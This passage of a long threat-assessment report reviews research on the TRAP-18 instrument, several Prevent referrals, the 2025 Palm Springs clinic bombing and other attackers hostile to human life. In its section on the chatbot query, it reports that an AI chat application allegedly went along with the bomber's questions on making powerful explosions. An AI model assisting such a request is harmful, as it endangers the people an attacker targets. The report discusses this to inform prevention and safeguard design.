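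The case against adding up the items is not conclusive. In a study of 58 American "sovereign citizens", who deny the government's authority over them, researchers used the number of items present to classify each person as violent or non-violent and were right for 44 (76%). Calling everyone violent would have been right for 30. Allely and Wicks also point out that the rule for setting urgency is itself a rudimentary scoring system, which researchers can test like any other.

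### Do different assessors agree?

An instrument is of little use if two trained assessors reach different answers about the same person. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two assessors agree on 90% of ratings and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

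In a 2015 study of 22 European attackers, Meloy and colleagues reported a mean kappa of 0.895 for TRAP-18, with individual items ranging from 0.69 to 1.0. Agreement was very good, but the raters were researchers with plenty of time, working from files on completed attacks. It may be lower among busy staff. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six instruments, including TRAP-18. Kappas ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 in research settings. Only two studies measured agreement in the field, and one found values as low as 0.47.

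### Do the items distinguish attackers from other people?

Many studies of TRAP-18 have no comparison group. Kupper and Meloy, in *TRAP-18 Indicators Validated Through the Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Targeted Violence Manifestos*, examined statements by 30 people who had attacked or planned to, four of them mainly out of hatred for humanity. They found 17 of the 18 items in at least one statement, and an average of 4.5 warning behaviours per statement. This shows that an assessor can identify the items from language alone, which would be useful if a manifesto were found before an attack.

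The manifestos are weak evidence that the items indicate danger, partly because the researchers included a manifesto only if it justified violence by giving a grievance, an ideology or a violent intention. Several items were therefore almost bound to appear. A better test would mix these manifestos with angry essays by efilists and others who never hurt anyone, and ask assessors to tell them apart without knowing who wrote which.

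A few studies compare attackers with other people of concern. Meloy and colleagues (2019) compared 33 North American attackers with 23 people whom the police or mental health services had considered a possible danger but who did not attack. Seven items were more common among the attackers, including pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. Direct threats were more common among those who did not attack. Leakage did not distinguish the groups, perhaps because it had often brought the non-attackers to someone's attention.

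The raters in that study knew who had attacked, and had worked closely on some of the cases. Böckler and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by having four researchers rate 80 German Islamists without knowing which of them had attacked. Twenty had carried out attacks, and the others had been convicted of offences such as spreading propaganda or sending money. The attackers differed from the others most in pathway behaviour, and also in novel aggression, energy burst and last resort.

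Part of this result is close to circular. The pathway item records preparation, which an attack normally requires, so it is unsurprising that attackers showed more of it than people who sent money abroad. The findings on last resort and novel aggression are more informative, because someone could plan an attack without showing either.

Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues combined the available results and found a correlation of 0.62 between TRAP-18 ratings and violence, with a plausible range from 0.35 to 0.77. That is fairly strong, but the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. All the studies were also retrospective, so the outcome was already known when the researchers rated the case. The review found no study that tested any of the six instruments prospectively, by rating people first and waiting to see what they did. Clesle (2024) likewise found that evidence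 on whether such instruments predict violence was seldom available. The 2025 review covers research only up to the end of 2021, but the later work described here does not fill the gap.

### What looking back can show

Retrospective studies can show that an item is common among attackers and that trained people can agree on whether it was present. If they include a comparison group, they can also suggest which items should count most. Like the figures on leakage, they cannot show what proportion of people with an item will attack, or whether anyone would have recognised it before the attack.

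Studies can differ widely in how often they find the same item. In Meloy and Gill's 2016 study of 111 lone actors, at least 77% showed fixation. Brugh and colleagues found it in fewer than 20% of their 77 cases and marked all the others as unknown. The samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that the result depends heavily on the available records and on how researchers interpret the definition.

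Brugh and colleagues also checked what the urgency rule would have recommended. It called for active management in 73 of the 77 cases and monitoring in one more, but it missed the other three. Each of those three people had two longer-term characteristics, one fewer than the researchers required for a cluster, and every other item was unknown. An assessor could easily make the same mistake, because a form full of "unknown" can look reassuring when it means that nobody has investigated.

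Supporters of the instrument reply that it is meant to prevent violence, not predict it. That is a reasonable answer to demands for a precise probability, which no instrument could provide for events this rare, but the instrument still needs to be tested. A team that acts on one case today and leaves another until next month is assuming that the first person is more dangerous. If the instrument leads the team to get this wrong, help and surveillance go to the wrong people.

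Prospective research is difficult because a responsible team intervenes when it sees warning behaviours. If the person then does nothing, the team cannot know whether it prevented an attack or was wrong about him. The 2019 study has the same problem, because professionals had successfully managed its 23 non-attackers, some of whom might otherwise have attacked. Teams could still store dated ratings before anyone knows the outcome and follow everybody, including people whose cases they closed. They could also ask a second assessor to judge the same cases without the instrument. Such a study would have to use assaults and weapons offences as proxies for attacks, but even an imperfect one would be a large improvement.

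Meloy developed TRAP-18 and earns income from its distribution and training. Each user needs an annual licence from its publisher, MHS (2024). Meloy is an author of 10 of the 17 articles that Allely and Wicks reviewed. Six of those 10 are empirical, and only two of the six disclose the income, although two others state that the researchers' stake in the work may have biased the results. Independent researchers have found some similar patterns, but Singh, Grann and Fazel reported in 2013 that studies of violence assessment instruments tend to be more favourable when the developers are among the authors.

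Meloy describes TRAP-18 as the most scientifically validated instrument of its type. It may well have the most published studies, but Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify recommending one instrument over another. They regard all six instruments they reviewed as useful checklists and advise against basing important security decisions on any of them alone. That is probably the best way to use TRAP-18 with Daniel. It will keep the team from forgetting to ask about a recent act of violence, but they can't use it to estimate how likely he is to attack.

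### Choosing what to do

Unlike ordinary violence risk assessment, threat assessment should always lead to a plan for managing the person. The usual measures include further interviews, contact with relatives, treatment, safety plans for places he might target, and checks on what he posts. Each measure should address something the team has found. Daniel has lost his job, is sleeping badly and owns a handgun, and only reading his posts would not address any of these problems.

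The first interview can reduce the danger by giving Daniel someone to talk to and showing him that other people have noticed. It can make things worse if he feels humiliated, so the interviewer's tone matters. If the first conversation goes well, the same person should return for the next one. Treatment may help with depression, drinking or psychosis. It isn't meant to cure him of efilism, and he will probably stop attending if he thinks it is.

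Daniel's sister can tell the team when something changes, and she may be the only person who can persuade him to accept help. But she should not be made responsible for guarding him. The team needs to ask whether she is safe, agree with her on what to report, and give her a phone number that someone will answer at night. It should also be careful about how it uses her information, because Daniel may cut her off if he learns that she called.

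Removing a weapon is often the most urgent measure. Daniel might agree to let a relative or the police store his gun. If he refuses, many American states let a judge order the gun temporarily removed when he poses a danger to himself or others. Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 Californian cases in which judges issued such orders after someone threatened or seemed to be planning a mass shooting. None of the shootings had happened by the time of the study. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the orders prevented shootings, because most people who make such threats would not have carried them out anyway.

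The police can arrest Daniel if he has committed a crime, and should if he is about to attack. A doctor may be able to detain him in hospital if he is severely ill and dangerous. Either measure stops him for a while, but he may be released within days, angrier and with less to lose, so the team has to start planning for his release as soon as he is detained. The team can also monitor his posts, which may reveal a change in him but won't cause one.

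All of these measures can harm someone who was never going to attack and may add to the loneliness and unemployment that the team is trying to reduce. The team should begin with the mildest measure that deals with the danger and use force only when waiting would be riskier.

### Does management work?

Some of the best evidence comes from Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which police and the National Health Service set up in 2006 to deal with people who pursue politicians and the royal family. Its police officers and psychiatric nurses share an office. They read the worrying letters and reports that public figures receive, check police and health records, and persuade local services to treat people who need care.

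James and colleagues, who helped to create the centre, described 100 of its early cases in 2010, all of moderate or high concern. Of these people, 86 had a psychotic illness. After the centre intervened, local services admitted 57 to hospital and community teams took on another 26. The staff's level of concern fell to low in 80% of cases. In 2016, James and Farnham compared the behaviour of 100 people before and after the centre dealt with them. They found that these people made fewer worrying communications or approaches afterwards and had fewer contacts with the police.

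These results suggest that treatment can stop much alarming behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it prevents attacks, which are too rare for a sample of 100 to show an effect. The studies also had no untreated comparison group. People come to the centre's attention when they are at their worst, and some would have calmed down without help. The researchers were also assessing their own service, although police contacts are harder to bias than the staff's level of concern.

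The method may not work as well for Daniel. A man who believes he is the rightful king may lose interest in the palace once medication controls his psychosis, but Daniel's belief that life contains too much suffering is not a delusion, and no drug will remove it. The team can still copy the cooperation between police and health staff, who otherwise often each have only part of the information about a person.

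### When the person wants to die

Most threats of punishment work only if a person wants to live and stay out of prison. Someone who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear a long sentence, and a promortalist may think death would do him good, so harsher penalties are unlikely to deter him. Armed guards may stop him from reaching a target, but the risk of being shot may not deter him, because he may want the police to kill him.

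Suicide prevention can help because it does not depend on fear. Most suicidal people never hurt anyone else, so a wish to die is not evidence of a planned attack. But when someone wants to die and is also planning an attack, keeping him alive through a crisis may also protect the people he would have killed. The wish to die often comes and goes, even in someone whose opinions about life stay the same. A team that asks Daniel what has changed since March may learn more than one that asks why he thinks life is bad.

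One common method is a safety plan, in which a patient and a clinician write down the signs that a crisis is coming, what helps, whom to call and how to keep dangerous objects out of reach. Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at emergency departments for American veterans. About 3% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. Hospitals did not assign patients to the two groups at random, so other differences may explain some of the gap.

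Removing guns also helps. Swanson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Connecticut had prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 people whose guns the police removed under a court warrant. No study has shown that either measure prevents attacks by people who want to die. Both measures are still worth using because they are likely to save some lives, even if the person never meant to hurt anyone else.

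Daniel's views complicate the treatment. A clinician who tells him that life is a gift will start an argument that he has practised for six years. It is better to work on his sleep, his loneliness and the next few days, and to ask what has kept him alive so far. Even if he believes that nobody should have been born, he may still have reasons to stay alive, such as not wanting his sister to find his body.

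Health staff must ask about harm to others as well as suicide. If they ask only about suicide and he truthfully denies being suicidal, they may discharge him without hearing about the clinic. Suicide is especially common in the weeks after people leave a psychiatric hospital, so the team should know the discharge date in advance and arrange to see him soon afterwards.

### Closing a case

At every meeting, the team should set a date for its next review, when it should go through the 18 items again. Suppose that after four months Daniel has given up the gun, has a part-time job and is seeing a therapist. He still calls himself an efilist, but he no longer talks about the clinic, and his sister says he has started making jokes again. The team could now see him less often. It could close the case later if the improvement lasts and someone who knows him has agreed to call if it doesn't.

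Case management can succeed even if the person of concern keeps his beliefs. The team should record what it thought the danger was, what changed, and what would justify reopening the case.

### The Southport referrals

A British case shows the risk of closing a file because officials cannot identify an ideology. On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and tried to murder eight other children and two adults. Prevent, the government programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists, had received three referrals about him between December 2019 and April 2021, when he was 13 and 14.

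The first referral concerned his interest in school shootings. The second was about posts on the former Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi, and the third came after he looked up conflicts, including terrorist attacks in London. Officers closed all three without sending him to Channel, the part of Prevent in which police, schools, and health and social services agree on a voluntary support plan.

The government's review of these decisions, published in February 2025, concluded that officers had paid too much attention to the absence of a distinct ideology and too little to his grievances, his complex needs and how susceptible he was to being drawn into violence. They had also given too little weight to his repeated referrals and his history of violence, which included attacking a pupil with a hockey stick at his former school in December 2019. The rules at the time had a category for people with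 a mixed, unstable or unclear ideology, and the review found that Channel should have taken his case.

Nobody can know whether Channel would have prevented the murders. Support was voluntary, and the last referral came more than three years before the attack. Other services had later chances to act. A public inquiry heard that police found him on a bus with a knife in March 2022, that he told them he wanted to stab someone, and that they took him home. A week before the murders, his father stopped a taxi from taking him to his former school but did not call the police.

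An assessor using TRAP-18 would have had less reason to close the case for lack of an ideology, because ideology is only one of the 18 items and is not a warning behaviour. His statements to the police in 2022 were leakage, which is enough on its own to call for active management. This judgement benefits from hindsight, though, and most of the research on TRAP-18 is about adults.

Officials can close a case too soon even when the person's ideology is clear. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the politician David Amess in 2021 in the name of Islamic State, had entered Channel as a teenager in 2014. He left within months, after a single meeting with the specialist who was supposed to discuss his beliefs with him. A second official review found that he had left too soon. In both cases, officials needed to establish whether the danger had passed, and they could not do that from the label on the file.

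In July 2025, David Anderson, then the interim independent commissioner of Prevent, recommended that the programme continue to accept people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no fixed ideology. Efilists do have an ideology, but they could be overlooked because an official who has never heard of it may record it as "none" or treat it purely as a symptom of depression. Daniel's sister would then have to wait until he said something worse before Prevent might accept him.

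## The 2025 Palm Springs bombing, worked through step by step

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI said it had not known of Bartkus before the bombing, though he might have had contact with other agencies (Hernandez, 2025, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*). Unlike the Southport case, this one has no closed referral to examine.

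Much of what the public knows about the preparations comes from a criminal complaint against Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, Washington. Prosecutors accused him of supplying Bartkus with an explosive precursor, a chemical used to make explosives. Park died before trial, so no court tested the accusation. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises the FBI affidavit behind the complaint and includes the standard reminder that a complaint contains only allegations.

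### What happened, and who could have noticed

*Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) takes the dates of Park's purchases and several of his posts from the complaint. *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* (Looft, Margolin and Kofsky, 2025) traces accounts that investigators believe belonged to Bartkus. In the timeline, "alleged" marks events whose source is the complaint or officials' statements about it. The last column is a judgement about what a sensible person could have concluded at the time.

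| Date | Event | Who could have known | Meaning without hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Park tries to recruit people to antinatalism online (alleged) | Anyone reading his posts | Little: a lawful opinion |
| 2019 or earlier, onwards | Bartkus appears to post videos about chemicals and homemade explosives | YouTube and its viewers | Some: a dangerous hobby |
| October 2022 to May 2025 | Park buys the precursor online in several orders (alleged) | The sellers | Some, if anyone saw the orders together |
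| January 2025 | Park ships about two-thirds of the eventual total to Bartkus (alleged) | Park and Bartkus | Little to anyone handling a parcel |
| 22 January | Bartkus asks an AI chat application how to make powerful explosions (alleged) | The company running it | Some: a reason to check the account |
| 25 January to 8 February | Park stays with Bartkus, and they run "experiments" in a garage (alleged) | Relatives in the house | Some, and more if they knew about the chemicals |
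| March | Park looks for antinatalists near him to hold protests or meetings (alleged) | Forum readers | Little: a lawful plan |
| April | Park says he would press a button to hasten extinction (alleged) | Anyone who saw the exchange | Little: a common efilist answer |
| 20 April | Bartkus's close friend Sophie Tinney dies | Her friends, online followers and detectives | A suicide risk for people close to her |
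| 5 to 15 May | Bartkus appears to post about explosives and his own death on a suicide forum | Members and moderators | A great deal: an urgent danger |
| Days before the attack | Park pays for a last shipment (alleged) | The seller, Park and Bartkus | Some, as with the earlier orders |
| 17 May | Bartkus bombs the clinic | Everyone | Too late |

It isn't clear how the two men met. Ding and colleagues, citing Akil Davis, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, report that the men met in online antinatalist forums. But CBS News' *Man charged in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing after being arrested* reports that Davis said the FBI had not confirmed how they met. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reports prosecutors' claim that the pair plotted for more than a year. The published evidence for such an early start is thin,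 though the claim may be true. Relatives told investigators that the men had been visiting each other for at least a year, but the visits alone don't show that they were plotting.

Four days after the bombing, Park flew to Warsaw on a ticket bought with cash. Polish authorities detained him on 30 May, and FBI agents arrested him in New York on 3 June. According to the Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* (2025), he reached a federal detention centre in Los Angeles on 13 June, under indictment for malicious destruction of property. He died there on 24 June, and the county medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. Federal officials had clear notice of the risk, because their affidavit recorded that he had tried to harm himself when Polish authorities confronted him. His death also meant the loss of the person most likely to know when Bartkus chose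 a clinic and whether Bartkus had told anyone.

### Which signs stood out at the time

Few of Park's posts would have justified a call to the police at the time, though they look sinister now. In 2016 he allegedly wrote, "When people are lost and distraught, death is always an option." That is a reason to worry about suicide, his own or a reader's. In a March 2025 post that drew no public comments, he was looking for company at protests, which is mildly reassuring if anything.

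His answer in April is harder to judge. Asked whether he would press a button that wiped out a tribe of people and sped up the extinction of life on Earth, he replied "Yes". Unlike the efilists' usual red button, this one would kill a particular group while everyone else lived on, so his answer suggests that he didn't think consent mattered. That view would deserve a second check if it were new, but Park's probably wasn't, since a relative told the FBI that he had held promortalist beliefs since high school. The chemicals were the only reason to check, and no reader of the exchange could see them.

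On 5 May, a forum user who was apparently Bartkus mentioned a failed suicide attempt involving a homemade explosive device. On 12 May he shared one of the YouTube videos. On 15 May he described plans for his death and mentioned "some extra drama that I probably shouldn't say haha". Forum members could have seen from the first post, twelve days before the attack, that he was a danger to his family and neighbours, because a suicidal man with explosives endangers the people around him whatever he intends. Nobody could have worked out from these posts that he meant to bomb a fertility clinic.

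Campbell's *What we know about the man the FBI believes bombed* quotes Palm Springs police chief Andy Mills as saying, two days after the bombing, that people in chat rooms "had to have known" that Bartkus was up to something. This was Mills's opinion, and the published summaries of the complaint do not identify any forum member who knew of the plan, except possibly Park.

People nearby had little information about Bartkus. A couple who had moved to Twentynine Palms a year earlier told the Los Angeles Times (*Fringe theories, a friend’s death and massive explosives*, 2025) that neither they nor anyone they had asked had ever seen him. Going unseen is odd in a small town, but plenty of harmless people rarely go out.

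### When the website and recording went public

Bartkus left a website that announced the bombing of an IVF clinic, along with a 30-minute recording in which he explained the attack. The website and recording count as leakage only if people could find them before the bombing.

The best evidence suggests that nobody could have found the recording online before the explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* reports that, according to data from the website, the recording was uploaded at the time of the explosion. The website also promised a video of the blast, which never appeared.

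However, in the same article, an FBI agent's affidavit describes the online material as including "a countdown to the bombing". A countdown has little purpose unless somebody can watch it, so part of the site may have been public beforehand. But the agent also listed a video of the bombing, which the newspaper says Bartkus never posted, so the agent may have been describing what the site advertised. The text mentions Tinney's death, so Bartkus must have finished that part after 20 April, in the four weeks before the bombing, but this doesn't show when he published it.

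On present evidence, the website and recording gave no usable warning. That conclusion could change if server records show that the page was public before the bombing. Even if it was up for only two days, a worried reader could have learned the type of target from it and called the FBI.

### Coding the warning behaviours

The coding below is this report's own and was done with hindsight. It applies the eight warning behaviours of TRAP-18 to press accounts and official summaries, without access to the case files or help from a trained assessor.

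| Warning behaviour | Coding | Basis | Visible before the attack to anyone but Park? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Present | Chemicals, the chatbot query and the alleged experiments | Partly, to relatives and the chatbot company |
| Fixation | Unknown | Strong preoccupation, but little record of whether it was growing or damaging his life | Partly, online |
| Identification | Present | Declared a "war" and presented himself as a successor to earlier attackers | Not as far as is known |
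| Novel aggression | Unknown | No reported violence against anyone else, but little is known of his life | Not known |
| Energy burst | Unknown | The FBI was still asking the public about his movements after the attack | Not known |
| Leakage | Unknown | Had expressed ideas of attacking clinics, but it is unclear to whom or when | Not known |
| Last resort | Present | Wrote about what had finally put him "over the edge" | Not as far as is known |
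| Directly communicated threat | Absent | No reported threat to the clinic or the police | No |

The most important unknown is whether Bartkus leaked his intent. The local television station KESQ reported that, according to an FBI task force document, he had previously expressed ideas of attacking clinics. If he told a friend or wrote this on a forum, it was leakage and included a type of target, but it was not leakage if the FBI was referring to the recording. If he told Park, that would be hard to distinguish from planning with him. The hint about "extra drama" does not settle the question, because it expresses no intent to hurt anyone.

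The evidence for identification is fairly good. Pozzoli points out that the website's question-and-answer format follows the writings of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Bartkus also cited the Sandy Hook school shooter as a forerunner. Last resort is harder to judge. Bartkus complained that platforms censored efilist ideas and said he wanted to get people's attention, which suggests he had given up on argument. A stricter assessor might want an explicit statement that only violence was left.

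Direct threats are the only item coded absent. The clinic and the FBI both had good reason to look for an earlier threat and to mention any they found, so the lack of any mention is evidence that none was made. The lack of reports of novel aggression is much weaker evidence of its absence, because the attacker could have been in a fight that no reporter heard about.

The evidence for both identification and last resort apparently became public only at the time of the bombing. Before then, an outsider could probably have established only pathway behaviour. That would have been enough to call for active management under the TRAP-18 urgency rule, which would have been the right answer. But this does little to show the instrument's value, because anyone who learned that a suicidal man was testing explosives should have acted without a checklist. The failure came before any assessment, when nobody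 passed the information on.

### Where someone could have stepped in

The suicide-forum posts were probably the best opportunity to intervene. A member or moderator would have had to treat them as an emergency on a site where talk of suicide was normal, and someone would then have had to identify the user. The video he shared offered a way to do that, since Google, which owns YouTube, might have had identifying details for the account and could have disclosed them in an emergency. Local police could then have made a welfare check, knowing that there might be explosives in the house.

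Officers might have found a lot in the bomber's garage in early May. KABC's *Online trail reportedly reveals website dedicated to Palm Springs bombing* (2025) reports that, after the bombing, a neighbour said an investigator had described the garage as "an explosives laboratory". It took almost three days to make the area safe. How much of the material was already there in early May is not public, and officers would have needed consent, a warrant or an emergency to go in.

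Bartkus's relatives told investigators that, months before the bombing, he and Park were "running experiments" in the garage. Officials say the family had not raised any concerns. The experiments may have seemed normal to them, because Bartkus had built rockets for years and, his father told reporters, had made stink bombs and smoke bombs as a child. Reporting him would also have meant thinking of him as a possible criminal. Calling the fire service about chemicals stored at home would have been much easier, and a fire inspector might have recognised the danger. The family also had a practical reason to worry about fire, because Bartkus had accidentally burned down their house when he was young.

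The explosives videos were public for longer than any other sign. YouTube removed the channels after the attack under its violent extremism policy. Mills argues that people who saw Bartkus experimenting with explosives should have reported it, and that seems right for videos that appeared to show tests of explosive devices. But most viewers would have needed a reason to think he was more than a reckless hobbyist. YouTube would also have had to tell the police, because deleting the channels would have removed the evidence while leaving whatever was in his garage. A visit from an officer who knew something about explosives would have been a modest response, even if Bartkus had turned out to be harmless.

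### The friend's death

Tinney, 27, was well known in online circles that shared her antinatalist views. On 20 April, 27 days before the bombing, her boyfriend Lars Nelson killed her. Gig Harbor Now's *Suspect in Fox Island killing sentenced to 90 months following plea agreement* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to second-degree murder. The prosecution and the defence agreed that she had spent months persuading him to do it.

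The Long Beach Post found Bartkus's account of the friendship on the website. He wrote that he had not known how much her death would affect him, and that they had agreed that if one of them died, the other would probably soon follow. His account is the only published evidence of a pact, but he did seem more depressed after she died, according to a law enforcement bulletin seen by the Los Angeles Times.

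Bereavement by suicide is a recognised risk factor for suicide, so a friend or relative who knew how close Bartkus and his friend were would have had reason to check on him, even without knowing anything about terrorism. Bartkus's father knew of the friendship and that his son had visited her in Washington, although he said he had not seen his son for about a decade. The relatives who lived with Bartkus were better placed to ask how he was coping and whether he had thought of killing himself, and to get him to a doctor.

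Detectives in Washington had another possible route to Bartkus, through Tinney's messages. According to Nelson's lawyer, Tinney had also encouraged Nelson to take his own life after hers. If the detectives had learned this early on, they could have asked whether she had made similar arrangements with other people and warned those people's families. This would have been sensible, though unusual in a murder investigation where the suspect had reported the death himself and was already under arrest. A good conversation with Bartkus might not have stopped the attack, but it would have reached him in the weeks when his state of mind seems to have changed most.

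### The chatbot query

Bartkus asked the chatbot about explosions on 22 January, 115 days before the attack, which would have left the police plenty of time to act. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* doesn't name the chatbot and says that both Bartkus and Park used it. The New York Times also says that both men used it, but the Justice Department's summary attributes the 22 January research to Bartkus alone, and Park had not yet arrived by then. The New York Times quotes one exchange in which the chatbot went along with the questions.

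A refusal would have been the simplest safeguard, though he might have found the information elsewhere. To warn the police, the company would have had to flag and review the conversation, and it would have needed a rule for users who ask how to do something dangerous but don't say why. A rule based on stated intent would have missed him if he asked only technical questions. The published accounts do not show whether he wrote anything about his beliefs or about hurting people.

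This is a good reason to treat explosives as an exception. When someone asks how to make the most powerful blast possible, a reviewer should check the rest of the account before deciding there is no sign of intent. Students, miners and novelists also ask about explosives, so the question alone should not be grounds for sending police to someone's home. In this case, the question might have been enough if the company had also found talk of suicide in the same account, but that is speculation.

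### The chemical purchases

Someone could have acted on the chemical orders without judging anyone's opinions. Park allegedly placed them over more than two and a half years, and any one of them may have looked ordinary. A seller could have asked what an order was for and reported an unconvincing answer. To recognise and report the pattern, someone would have needed to see the orders together and have a clear rule about when to tell the FBI.

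An investigator would then have found Park before Bartkus. By late January, tracing where the chemical had gone would have led the investigator to Twentynine Palms. The last shipment came only days before the attack, so only an immediate report would have helped. Of all the possible interventions, this one would have needed the most administrative work, but it would have worked even if neither man had ever mentioned extinction.

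### Does "lone actor" fit?

Bartkus meets the definition of a lone actor, which allows for others who knew about the attack or helped with it. The police believed he was alone at the scene, and no group is known to have directed him. But Park was allegedly more than a supplier. He stayed for two weeks, took part in the experiments and shared Bartkus's beliefs. Davis described the partnership as "equal", while Bartkus's father called his son "a follower". The father had not seen him for years, and Davis was describing allegations that no jury heard.

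If Park knew what the chemicals were for, two men prepared the attack and one carried it out. "Lone attacker" would then be accurate only for the morning of 17 May, not for the months of preparation before it. This matters for prevention because a partner leaves traces of his own. Park's orders, parcels and visit gave sellers and two families extra chances to notice something. Davis said that no law enforcement agency was really tracking either man. Someone who prepared an attack entirely alone would have offered fewer chances, so Palm Springs should not be taken as a typical example of how much a solitary attacker reveals.

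## Other attackers hostile to human life

In the winter of 1971–72, two young men in Chicago who wanted to kill most of humanity had to look for helpers, and some of the people they approached reported them. Their group, R.I.S.E., never attacked anyone. By contrast, the man accused of supplying the Palm Springs bomber already shared the bomber's beliefs. Three school shootings also appear to involve hostility to human life in general: Jokela in Finland in 2007, Sandy Hook in Connecticut in 2012, and Madison in Wisconsin in 2024. There is no good evidence that any of these attackers was an efilist, and their writings and alleged statements express more contempt for people than pity for their suffering.

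Four cases are far too few to calculate meaningful percentages, and they are known only because somebody killed or planned to kill. The Finnish Ministry of Justice's *Jokela School Shooting on 7 November 2007* (2009) notes that many schools received threats after that attack and another at Kauhajoki in 2008. A list of attackers leaves out anyone who made such a threat but did not act on it.

Palm Springs appears to be the only attack or foiled plot of 2025 or 2026 with a well-documented pro-extinction motive. Baumgartner groups it with Madison and with a 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Tennessee, whose attacker wrote "NO LIVES MATTER" in a manifesto. The slogan is weak evidence that the attacker wanted humanity to end, because No Lives Matter is also the name of an offshoot of 764, the online blackmail network, and Baumgartner himself describes the attacker's outlook as a mixture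 of racial hatred, despair and the influence of earlier killers.

| Case | Belief | What they revealed, and to whom | How long before | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.I.S.E., 1972 | Most people should die so that a chosen few can start again | The plan, to possible recruits | Two months at most before the arrests | Recruits reported them, and police arrested both men |
| Jokela, 2007 | Contempt for humanity, mixed with hopes of revolution | Threats, to other teenagers; hints of a school attack, to online contacts | About three months for the threats; the last two nights for the clearest hints | A youth worker spoke to him and to the head teacher |
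| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Unknown; disputed recordings express hatred of life | Possibly a plan, according to one unconfirmed account | About four years, if the account is right | Police allegedly replied that they could do nothing |
| Madison, 2024 | Hatred of humanity, in a text found in her room | Enthusiasm for mass shootings, to online contacts | At least seven months | No known report of the messages before the attack |

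### A plot that needed helpers

Petaque and Braden (1978), in *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?*, identify the two men as Allan Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, students at a Chicago city college. Police arrested them on 18 January 1972, and prosecutors charged them with planning to put deadly bacteria in the city's water. The journalist Koerner (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E*, quotes a case study that dates the group's founding to mid-November 1971, about two months before the arrests.

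The men wanted to save nature by killing most of humanity with disease and starting again with a select few. They first planned to target the whole world, then narrowed the plan to five states around Chicago. Their view was not strictly pro-extinction, because they wanted some people to survive.

Leakage is usually explained psychologically, but Schwandner and Pera had a practical reason to talk. They wanted helpers for an enormous plan and founders for a new human race. To recruit them, they had to describe mass murder to people who might disapprove, and some did. This counts as leakage even under the strict definition that excludes talk among sympathisers. Someone who can carry out an attack alone, such as a teenager with access to a gun, does not have to take that risk.

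The plot might have failed even if no one had informed on it. Koerner notes that newspapers treated the two men as incompetent fools, though according to the case study they produced some material that could have done serious harm. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) examined more than 270 alleged cases involving biological agents and found that people who wanted to cause mass casualties had lacked the ability to do it. The survey stops at the end of 2000, so it is a poor guide to what such people could do now. The recruits could not have known whether the plan would work, and they were right to report it.

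### What people knew at Jokela

On 7 November 2007, an 18-year-old student shot eight people dead at his school in Jokela and then killed himself. He had written in his diary in March that he would begin an operation against humanity and would be armed by autumn. Nobody else is known to have read the diary at the time, but from August several teenagers told a local youth worker that he was behaving strangely and had said they would die in a coming revolution. They feared he would hurt himself or somebody else.

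The youth worker took the threats seriously and talked to the attacker three times, the last less than a week before the attack, but he mentioned no plan. The youth worker also went twice to the head teacher, who already knew about the threats and promised to keep an eye on him. The head teacher was among the people he killed. Because he was 18, he could stop the school from discussing any of this with his parents.

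Other people had information that neither the youth worker nor the head teacher seems to have put together:

- His parents had asked for a referral to a psychiatric clinic the previous winter. The health service refused because his symptoms seemed mild and the queues were long.
- A medical examination for military service in the spring of 2007 put him in a category that would have meant a three-year deferment on mental health grounds.
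- The police gave him a gun permit in October without meeting him or asking for a medical certificate. They had turned down his first choice of gun as too powerful for target shooting, so they had examined the weapon more closely than the applicant.
- On the last two nights, he implied to a member of an online forum about the Columbine school shooting that he would take his gun to school. When the other person asked for details, he gave none.

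The Finnish Ministry of Justice's investigation commission concluded that his behaviour had suggested he was planning to kill and that people had failed to interpret it correctly. That conclusion relies less on hindsight than usual, because the teenagers reported the threats when he made them. Anyone who had seen both the permit application and the youth worker's notes in October would have had good grounds for a full assessment, and he did not buy the gun until 2 November.

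The commission recommended two measures that would not have required anyone to decide what the student really thought about humanity. It wanted schools to adopt a set procedure for assessing threats, and pointed to one developed in Germany. It also wanted Finland to make preparing to kill someone a crime, partly to give police a better chance of identifying a person who discussed such plans online.

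### What people knew at Madison

On 16 December 2024, 15-year-old Natalie Rupnow killed a teacher and a 14-year-old student at her school in Madison, wounded six other people and killed herself. According to a criminal complaint against her father, summarised in *Father of teenager who shot and killed 2 at Wisconsin religious school* (Bauer and Richmond, 2025), police found a six-page document called "War Against Humanity" in her room. In it she called humanity "filth" and wrote that she admired school shooters.

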